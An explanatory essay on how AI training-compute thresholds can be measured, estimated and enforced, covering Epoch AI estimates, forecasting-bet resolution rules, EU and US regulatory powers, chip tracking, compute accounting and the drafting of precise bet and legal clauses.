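| Size of the installation | Owns the machine | Demands an inventory or inspects the site | Estimate it from power use and satellite images |
| Operations used in training | Usually can't see them | Calculates them from logs | Estimate them, with a margin of 3 to 31 times |

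Someone who tests a model through the developer's online service can observe less of how it runs than an organiser who runs it on their own machine. In FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI could enforce a cap of $300 per problem on GPT-6 Astra because it could count tokens and look up their price. It couldn't have enforced a cap of eight chips, because OpenAI ran the hardware.

### Estimates of closed models

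When a developer publishes neither the size of a model nor the chip-hours used to train it, Epoch AI looks for indirect evidence. It estimated the compute for Mistral Large from the known cost of training and the price of renting chips from a cloud company. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI converted into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations. It had even less information about Claude Opus 4. It assumed that Opus was larger than an earlier Sonnet model and estimated 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold of 10^26.

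For many other models, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the closed model's score, and takes the median across tests. When Epoch AI checked the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. In two of the seven comparisons it published, the estimate was above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations when the true figure was below it. One of the two was Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24 operations but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25.

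Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer. It lists them as probably above 10^25 and gives no figure. Eight of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list have no figure, and Epoch AI named another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but might be above it. The correct answer to a bet on the number of models above 10^25 could therefore have been anywhere from 33 to 55, even if Epoch AI was right about every model on the list.

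Company statements can narrow estimates of training compute without settling whether a particular model stayed under a limit. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that its claim that most 2026 Claude models used no more than 10^26 operations includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. He thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26. This is a reasonable reading, but it isn't certain enough to settle a bet on Opus 4.8.

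### The missing total for GPT-6 Astra

There seems to be no published operation count for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations ends in mid-2025, and Grok 4 was still Epoch's largest known run a year later. Some of the numbers needed to estimate GPT-6 Astra's count are public. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing the model's training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar figure.

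The article also describes the 100,000 units as server racks, which can't be right. At 72 chips per rack, that would be 7.2 million GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each of these chips as 2.53 H100s, so the racks would hold the equivalent of 18 million H100s, but NVIDIA had sold only about 13 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), an article on an Argentine news site, puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days but doesn't name a source. With 100,000 chips at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 90 days gives:

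100,000 × 2.53 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 7.8 × 10^26

A run of 120 days gives 1.04 × 10^27. If utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the total was between 5.8 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27, and 8-bit training could have doubled it. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion can't narrow this range, because it is the same number of chips and days multiplied by $2.50 to $3.50 an hour.

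The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question uses a threshold of 10^27, in the middle of this range. Astra may already have crossed it, but if neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI publishes a figure, the question stays open, and a forecaster who was right about the training run could still lose.

Questions that count models have the same problem. From earlier trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If far fewer appear in its database, missing disclosures may be part of the reason.

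### An arbiter, a default or a burden of proof

Bettors can prepare for a missing figure in several ways. Suppose they agree on a 60% chance that a model used at least 10^27 operations, and a 50% chance that anyone will publish a reliable total by the deadline. Suppose also that publication doesn't depend on whether the model reached that threshold.

| Rule if nobody publishes a total | Chance of "Yes" | Chance of the correct answer | Chance of no answer |
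|---|---|---|---|
| The question resolves "No" | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| The question resolves "Yes" | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| The bettors get their stakes back | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| An arbiter decides and is right 80% of the time | 58% | 90% | 0% |

A default outcome takes no work to apply and leaves no room for dispute afterwards. But it can turn a bet about training into a bet about disclosure. Under the rule in the first row, "Yes" is worth 30 cents on the dollar even though there is a 60% chance that the event happened. Returning the stakes is fairer to both sides, but forecasters then gain nothing from having their money tied up for months. The assumption about publication is also doubtful, because a company proud of a record run may announce its size, while a company whose run is just above a legal threshold may prefer not to.

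An arbiter does best in this example only because of the assumed 80%. For Astra, the arbiter would have the same chip count and unsourced duration as everyone else, and might do little better than chance. Arbiters are more useful when there is plenty of evidence but it needs interpretation, such as when a company has published chip-hours without stating the number format.

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three. If the person betting on "Yes" must show that the whole range is above 10^26, a confident central estimate has to be at least about 3 × 10^26, and a "speculative" one at least 3.1 × 10^27, six times the estimate for Grok 4. If the person betting on "No" must show that the whole range is below 10^26, a confident estimate has to be under about 3.3 × 10^25. Whoever has the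 burden loses if a confident estimate falls between about 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26.

A standard of "more likely than not" favours neither side, because the central estimate decides the bet. RAND's question effectively uses this standard once Epoch AI has published a number. Christiano's Olympiad terms instead put the burden on the company by counting its silence about running time against it. The company could easily have answered, so its silence was some evidence that it had exceeded the limit. But it had no stake in the bet, and the person who would have lost money could not make it answer.

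### What regulators can demand

Regulators can compel companies to provide information about whether a limit was kept. In the EU, enforcement starts when the provider notifies the European Commission that a model has crossed 10^25 operations. If the Commission has doubts, it can demand documents and other information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model's online interface or source code.

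The power to demand records is more useful for checking a compute total than the power to evaluate the model. An evaluation can show that a model writes working attack code, which may justify designating it a systemic risk, but compute estimates based on the results would be off by a factor of two or more. Even records leave some doubt, because the Commission accepts an error of 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations and turns out to have used 1.1 × 10^25 hasn't necessarily hidden anything.

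The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a provider for breaking the main rules, refusing access, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

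California also starts with less information. A developer's transparency report doesn't have to include training compute, and a company whose models all stay below 10^26 doesn't have to publish a report. The state's attorney general would need some other reason to suspect that such a company had crossed the threshold, such as an employee's complaint or an outside estimate. An estimate that is too uncertain to settle a bet can still be good enough here, because it only has to justify asking for the records.

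### Identifying customers and locating chips

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so governments can learn about developers abroad from it. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent outside China. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, explains that exporters need a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule classifies subsidiaries by their ultimate parent company, and it covers intermediaries that knowingly serve Chinese firms.

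A run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on 760 chips. A customer who rented that many in each of 14 data centres could finish the run in nine months if the chips could work together efficiently. Whether the rule prevents this depends on how officials add up one customer's rentals across sites.

If a data centre doesn't answer questions about its customers, the rule treats it as potentially in violation. This puts the burden of proof on the company that has the contracts and gives it a reason to keep good records. However, an honest answer may still be wrong if a customer has hidden its owner. ChinaTalk gives the example of Megaspeed, an intermediary that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips and is now under criminal investigation in the US.

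The rule is harder to check because Chinese companies need no licence for compute that they use exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest items such as videos. A company that runs a video app could use the same chips to train a language model at night. Officials couldn't detect this by counting chips or checking the customer's identity, so they would have to examine what the chips were running. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule consistently.

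Chip-location proposals deal with smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying where they are. One method is to send the chip a message that only it can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and to time the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

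A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in a data centre in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, but not in mainland China. An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer without copying the chip's key to another machine. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because an ordinary network fault could also cause it.

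Enough chips are smuggled to make location checks worthwhile. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would buy 96,000 chips, enough for 10^26 operations in a month. But a location check wouldn't help with rented chips, because a company in Beijing can rent a machine in Johor that passes the check.

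### Power use and satellite images

Large sites are hard to hide because satellite images show the buildings, the electrical equipment and the cooling units on the roofs. Outsiders can use these to estimate a site's power, then convert that into a number of chips. For the conversion, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the server around it and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses in a modern data centre. For an H100, this gives about 1.37 kilowatts, nearly the same as SemiAnalysis's figure.

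A site drawing 44 megawatts could therefore hold about 32,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of the newer GB200s, which together would be equivalent to 56,000 H100s. Even with a perfect measurement of power, an observer who mistook H100s for GB200s would overestimate the site's computing speed by about 75%.

Epoch AI has used similar methods for whole companies. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

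These are good estimates of capacity, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether one model crossed a threshold. With 1.74 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, OpenAI could in principle perform 10^26 operations in less than two days, so its power use is compatible with dozens of such runs a year or none. Spending estimates have the same weakness. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 50 times the rental cost of a 10^26 run. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

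Observation from outside works better for rules about the site itself, such as a moratorium on sites above 20 megawatts. It can also reveal large differences between countries. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even if that estimate were off by a factor of two, Huawei's data centre would still be much smaller in capacity.

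Outside observation becomes less useful as developers need less compute for dangerous models. A three-month run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,200 H100s and four or five megawatts, and a cluster of that size could fit in one part of an ordinary data centre. backslashN worries that this trend undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. The concern is reasonable, although MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s would still cover such a cluster if governments could find it.

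### The Dean–Larsen accounts

Someone has to look at the developer's own logs to learn what the machines are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on November 17, proposes a scheme for this. It aims to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

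Each company would first log all its work in chip-hours. An entry for a research job would record the job's owner, the type of chip, the period, and the code and data used. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would link to that agent and to any other jobs that this job started. For inference, the log would record the model, the number of tokens, the account that requested them, and whether the company later used the output for training.

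The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. Epoch AI's ratio converts 96,000 hours on GB200s to about 243,000 H100-hours. That ratio compares arithmetic speed, but newer chips have improved more in other respects. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The ratio used to convert newer chips into H100s can change whether a company complies. Suppose research is capped at 20% of a company's compute, and the company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 newer chips to serve customers. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 29% and the company is over the cap. If each counts as 4.5, because that is its advantage in inference, research takes 18% and the company complies. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios, which would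 at least let outsiders redo the calculation.

Next, AI tools and human reviewers would sort the work into categories. "Capabilities" work includes training stronger models, generating data for them, running experiments to improve algorithms, and safety research that makes models more capable as a side effect. Computing used to detect misuse has its own category, so monitoring customers more carefully doesn't use up a company's allowance. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* similarly recommends that accounting rules not discourage developers from reducing risks. Companies would also estimate how many of their chips were idle.

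The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects. It would choose these projects at random, giving more weight to those that used more compute. A third-party auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty, first through the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later through financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They expect executives who could be liable to check the figures more carefully.

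Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They did not get this figure by auditing a real company. An error of 6% would be much smaller than that of an outside estimate, but 6% of a large company's compute is still a lot. For a company with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, it would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^26 operations in four weeks.

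The same logs could help a regulator check a training threshold. An auditor could add up the chip-hours for one model, then use the utilisation and number format in the developer's technical records to estimate the training compute. This takes much less judgement than checking a cap on capabilities research, because nobody has to decide whether an experiment was mainly about safety.

A complete halt would be simpler to check than a 20% cap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for inference. An auditor could then establish a violation by finding a single large training job, whereas under a 20% cap the auditor would also have to count all the other training jobs.

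### Privacy and trade secrets

Detailed logs could expose customers as well as companies. Dean and Larsen would include the text of users' conversations in the logs unless the developer has agreed not to keep the customer's data. A hospital or law firm might insist on such an agreement, and the auditor would then have to rely on token counts and account details. Other customers might not know that an outside auditor could read what they had typed.

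For developers, the biggest risk is probably the loss of code and data. If final training runs take only a tenth of a company's research compute, a rival that learned which experiments had worked could skip much of the other nine-tenths, which goes to experiments and other research. At OpenAI's 2024 spending, that share cost about $4.5 billion. The total number of operations used to train a finished model reveals far less, and Meta published enough for anyone to calculate it for Llama 3.1. Companies therefore have a weaker case for treating this total as a trade secret than for refusing to hand over their training code.

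How much an auditor needs to see depends on the rule. To check a threshold of 10^26 operations, the auditor needs chip types, hours, utilisation and the number format, but no customer conversations and very little code. A cap on research requires the auditor to know what each large job was for, which means reading at least some code. The company could let auditors read it on its own premises and publish only totals, as many firms do with financial accounts. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential, but a government that holds the logs of several competing developers would attract spies. Leaving the logs with the companies reduces that risk, though auditors then need a way to detect deleted or altered entries.

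## How could a clause be written to settle the hard cases?

Logs and estimates can settle a dispute only if the clause makes clear what someone has to prove. Suppose two people agree on this bet on January 1, 2027:

> By the end of 2028, a model running on one home computer will score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-2.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a clairvoyance test, in which a person who could see the future should be able to answer the question with certainty. This sentence fails the test because someone who could see every computer in the world in 2028 still wouldn't know whether a desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory is a "home computer". Everyday words caused a similar problem in a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for less than $100, described in Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. Near the end of 2021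 it was unclear what counted as a "restaurant" or as selling something "regularly", and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

The two people betting on ARC-AGI-2 should agree in advance on at least six cases: a desktop with very large shared memory, a machine with four graphics cards, a laptop that calls a remote model, a rented card, a compressed version of a data-centre model, and a card that goes on sale after they make the bet.

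### Adding one term at a time

The original sentence has 19 words. With the following additions, the bet has 141:

| Term | Added wording | Words | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or running | The limit covers running the model, not training it, and the model must work without a network connection. | 18 | Excludes models that search the web |
| Precision | The computer must run the same files, in the same number format, that earned the score. | 16 | Somebody has to test the compressed version separately |
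| Machine and date | The computer is a desktop PC with one 32 GB GeForce RTX 5090 and 64 GB of main memory, owned or rented. | 22 | Excludes other machines that people use at home |
| Aggregation | Working alone, it must finish each puzzle within one hour. | 10 | Somebody has to time it |
| Evidence | ARC Prize's published score on unpublished puzzles decides the 80%, and an arbiter checks the rest by running ten public puzzles on the PC with ARC Prize's settings. | 28 | Up to ten hours of checking |
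| Default | Without a qualifying score by December 31, 2028, the answer is "No", but if ARC Prize published no ARC-AGI-2 scores that year, both sides get their stakes back. | 28 | Favours "No" if ARC Prize tests few small models |

The first addition deals with the laptop that calls a remote model, and an arbiter can check it by disconnecting the computer.

The second term deals with compression. Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October 2026, takes up about 493 gigabytes in its 4-bit form, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). That averages 4.8 bits per parameter, so even the label "4-bit" is inexact. A 3-bit version would take up 306 gigabytes but might score lower. Without this term, a bettor could run the smaller version at home and claim the original's score.

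### A price, a speed or a named machine

The third addition requires the most thought. Prices changed too much in 2026 for a price limit to work well, though one seems to match the idea of a home computer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces RTX 5090 for $1,999, 5070 for $549* gives the card's launch price in January 2025 as $1,999. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) reports a US price of $9,400 in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* found offers as high as $12,000. The price then fell, but TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo, ma costa ancora il 236% in più* (2026) still put it at 236% above the list price, which would be about $6,700. A cap of $5,000 would allow the card at its list price but exclude it at all the later prices.

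A manufacturer's website may not list a price. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page, for example, shows only the placeholder "$XXX.XX". Bettors who want a price limit could use the method in TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which takes the lowest price at which a customer can actually buy any version of a card in each country. They would still have to choose a country and a date.

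A price limit can also conflict with a limit of one machine. Apple (2026) sells a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with 512 gigabytes of shared memory for at least $22,299. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, points out that two 256-gigabyte machines cost less. Four of the smaller machines cost roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), so two cost about $19,000. A $20,000 cap would allow the pair but not the single machine, while a one-machine rule would do the opposite. The date also matters, because prices change and models are withdrawn. Apple sold a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio for $9,499 in March 2025 but withdrew that option a year later, so for about seven months there was no current price for a new one.

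A speed limit doesn't depend on prices, but the speed counted for a card varies with the number format and the use of sparsity. NVIDIA lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations a second) for the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's launch table gives 838 trillion at 16 bits, which falls to 419 trillion without sparsity. A limit of 1,000 trillion operations a second would exclude the card by NVIDIA's figure but allow it by either 16-bit figure.

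Naming one machine avoids all these questions in 22 words. The clause needs the word "desktop" because NVIDIA also sells a laptop chip called the RTX 5090, whose specifications are closer to a desktop RTX 5080's, according to Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Video Card*. Naming the card also removes the need for a reference date. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* discusses a possible new generation of cards, but a result on one would count only if the same files also ran in time on the PC named in the clause.

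The choice of machine is somewhat arbitrary. A computer with four RTX 5090s fits in a home, but the cards alone can draw 2,300 watts. A standard American household circuit supplies only 1,800 watts, though a German socket could power the cards. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* describes the large Mac as something that, in theory, "any consumer can buy off the shelf". Bettors who agree can name the Mac instead and leave the other terms unchanged.

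### Several machines and slow answers

The words "working alone" rule out joining several home computers. Apple and Meta already promote this arrangement for Muse Spark Open, which is too large for one Mac once its working memory is included. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims that two Mac Studios "behave like one supercomputer", which a bettor could quote to argue that they are one machine. In Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), a cluster of four Macs produces more than 36 tokens a second.

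The time limit excludes models that run at home but are too slow to be useful. MacStories reports that a 512-gigabyte Mac ran GLM-5.2 at up to 17 tokens a second and Kimi K3, another large model, at up to three. In its cheaper runs on ARC-AGI-1, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample. An answer of that length would take 55 minutes at 17 tokens a second and more than five hours at three.

### Evidence and the default

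The bet takes the score from ARC Prize's unpublished puzzles and uses the public ones only to check memory and time, because a developer could train a model on the public answers. In the extreme case, a program that only stored those answers could run on any laptop. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common failures of forecasting questions, and this would be one.

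That makes the bet partly about which models ARC Prize chooses to test. If it tests a 500-gigabyte model but not the compressed version that fits on the PC, the answer is "No" even if the compressed version is just as good. The bettors can allow for this in the odds. Reversing the default would be worse, because "Yes" could then win without any evidence that a suitable model existed.

### 141 words or 32

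The full version would probably be too much work for a public forecasting site. Metaculus normally rejects questions that its administrators would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and timing ten puzzles could take ten hours. A shorter version replaces the machine with a limit on file size:

> By December 31, 2028, ARC Prize will publish a score of at least 80% on unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for model files that anyone can download and that total at most 20 GB.

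An administrator could check the size on the download page and the score on ARC Prize's site. Files of 20 gigabytes leave 12 gigabytes of an RTX 5090's memory for the model's working data, so the limit is a fair substitute for the card. The table compares the three versions, assuming that ARC Prize has published a score of 80% for the model in each case, or for the original model in the case of the compressed one:

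| Case | 19 words | 141 words | 32 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 GB Mac runs a 400 GB model | Arguable | No | No |
| PC with four RTX 5090s runs a 100 GB model | Arguable | No | No |
| Laptop calls a closed remote model | Arguable | No | No |
| Rented RTX 5090 PC runs a downloadable 15 GB model | Arguable | Yes, if fast enough | Yes |
| Untested 20 GB version of a 500 GB model | Arguable | No | No |
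| 48 GB card from 2027 runs a 40 GB model | Probably yes | Only if it also runs in time on the RTX 5090 PC | No |

The short version gives a definite answer in all six cases, but it doesn't limit inference. A small model would count even if it needed a day per puzzle on a home machine or wrote a thousand candidate solutions in a data centre. That is acceptable for most public questions, because anyone can check the clause in a few minutes. The longer version is worth the extra work for a large private bet.

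Fine print can also mislead people who read only the headline. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a LessWrong post, describes a Kalshi market on debt relief whose rules required an executive order or a law. The government granted the relief by another route, and traders who had missed the requirement lost money. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes checking whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. The headline of the long version should therefore say "one RTX 5090 PC" instead of "one home computer", or the owner of a large Mac could miss the restriction in the same way.

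### A rule for developers

A legal rule can start just as simply:

> A developer that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a safety framework.

These 18 words don't settle what happens if a developer distils a covered model, trains one jointly with another company or stops just under the line. A fuller version continues:

> The total includes all operations used to adjust the model's parameters or generate its training data, but not those used for experiments, safety tests or ordinary use. A multiplication and the addition after it count as two operations in any number format, and recomputation doesn't count. The threshold in force when training starts applies. Companies that train one model under an agreement other than a public licence share one total, and the duty applies to each of them. The duty also covers a model above 10^24 FLOP if the developer's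 covered models wrote or scored more than 10% of its training tokens. A developer whose total exceeds 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP must send the regulator its calculation and keep the logs for five years. If the logs are missing, the regulator may use the highest plausible estimate.

The rule now has 144 words. Unlike the bet, it needs no named chip. Each addition still leaves something to argue about or check:

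| Term | Words | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training or running | 22 | Whether an abandoned run was an experiment |
| Unit and precision | 18 | Very little, if the logs are complete |
| Reference date | 8 | When training started |
| Joint training | 21 | Whether a partner trained the model or only supplied data |
| Distillation | 24 | Where each token came from |
| Evidence | 20 | More filings for the regulator to read |
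| Default | 13 | Which estimates are plausible |

The reference date protects a developer whose run is under way when the threshold falls. It also creates a loophole, since a company that expects a lower threshold could start a small run the day before the change and extend it for years. A final date after which the old threshold no longer applies would close the loophole, but it would make the clause a sentence longer.

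**A distilled model.** A company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations and a student with 5 × 10^25, and the teacher writes 40% of the student's training tokens. The clause's opening sentence covers only the teacher, but the full rule covers both. The rule includes the word "scored" because a student can also learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The company could keep the student outside the rule by reducing the teacher's share to 9%, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice.

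The rule leaves out models trained on the output of another company's model. If it included them, it would apply to a start-up that spends about $2 million on a run of 10^24 operations and buys some of its training text from a large company's online service. The start-up might not know whether the model that produced the text was above the threshold. If legislators want to include such cases, the regulator should publish a list of covered models.

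Suppose two companies train a model jointly, each performing 6 × 10^25 operations in its own data centres. Each could claim to be below the threshold if the rule consisted only of its opening sentence. The full rule gives them a shared total of 1.2 × 10^26, so both have the duty. The exception for public licences matters because downloading an open model usually means accepting a licence, which is also an agreement. Without the exception, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a large open model would share its developer's total.

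**A model just under the line.** A developer reports 9.8 × 10^25 operations. The regulator first has to check whether that figure includes synthetic data and failed attempts in reinforcement learning. If the figure is right, the developer doesn't need a safety framework, but it does have to submit its calculation because it is above the filing line of 7.5 × 10^25, which leaves room for a 30% error in the developer's count. Developers can also stop just below the filing line, but they gain less, because a short filing adds little to the roughly $145 million that a run of that size costs at October 2026 prices.

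### Details now or decisions later

Drafters can leave some details out of the text. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, a LessWrong discussion, describes stating general principles and agreeing on a procedure for deciding the details when they come up. Two friends with $100 at stake could keep the original 19 words, name an arbiter and add two examples, such as "a 512 GB Mac doesn't count, but a rented gaming card does". This would save a lot of drafting, but neither friend could be sure how the arbiter would treat a four-card machine. On Metaculus, they couldn't appoint their own arbiter, because only the site's administrators can resolve questions.

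A legislature can leave some details to a regulator. The counting rules for recomputation and number formats are well suited to this because they are technical and may need updating as training methods change. The terms on joint training, distillation and missing logs belong in the law itself, because they determine which companies have duties and who bears the burden of proof.
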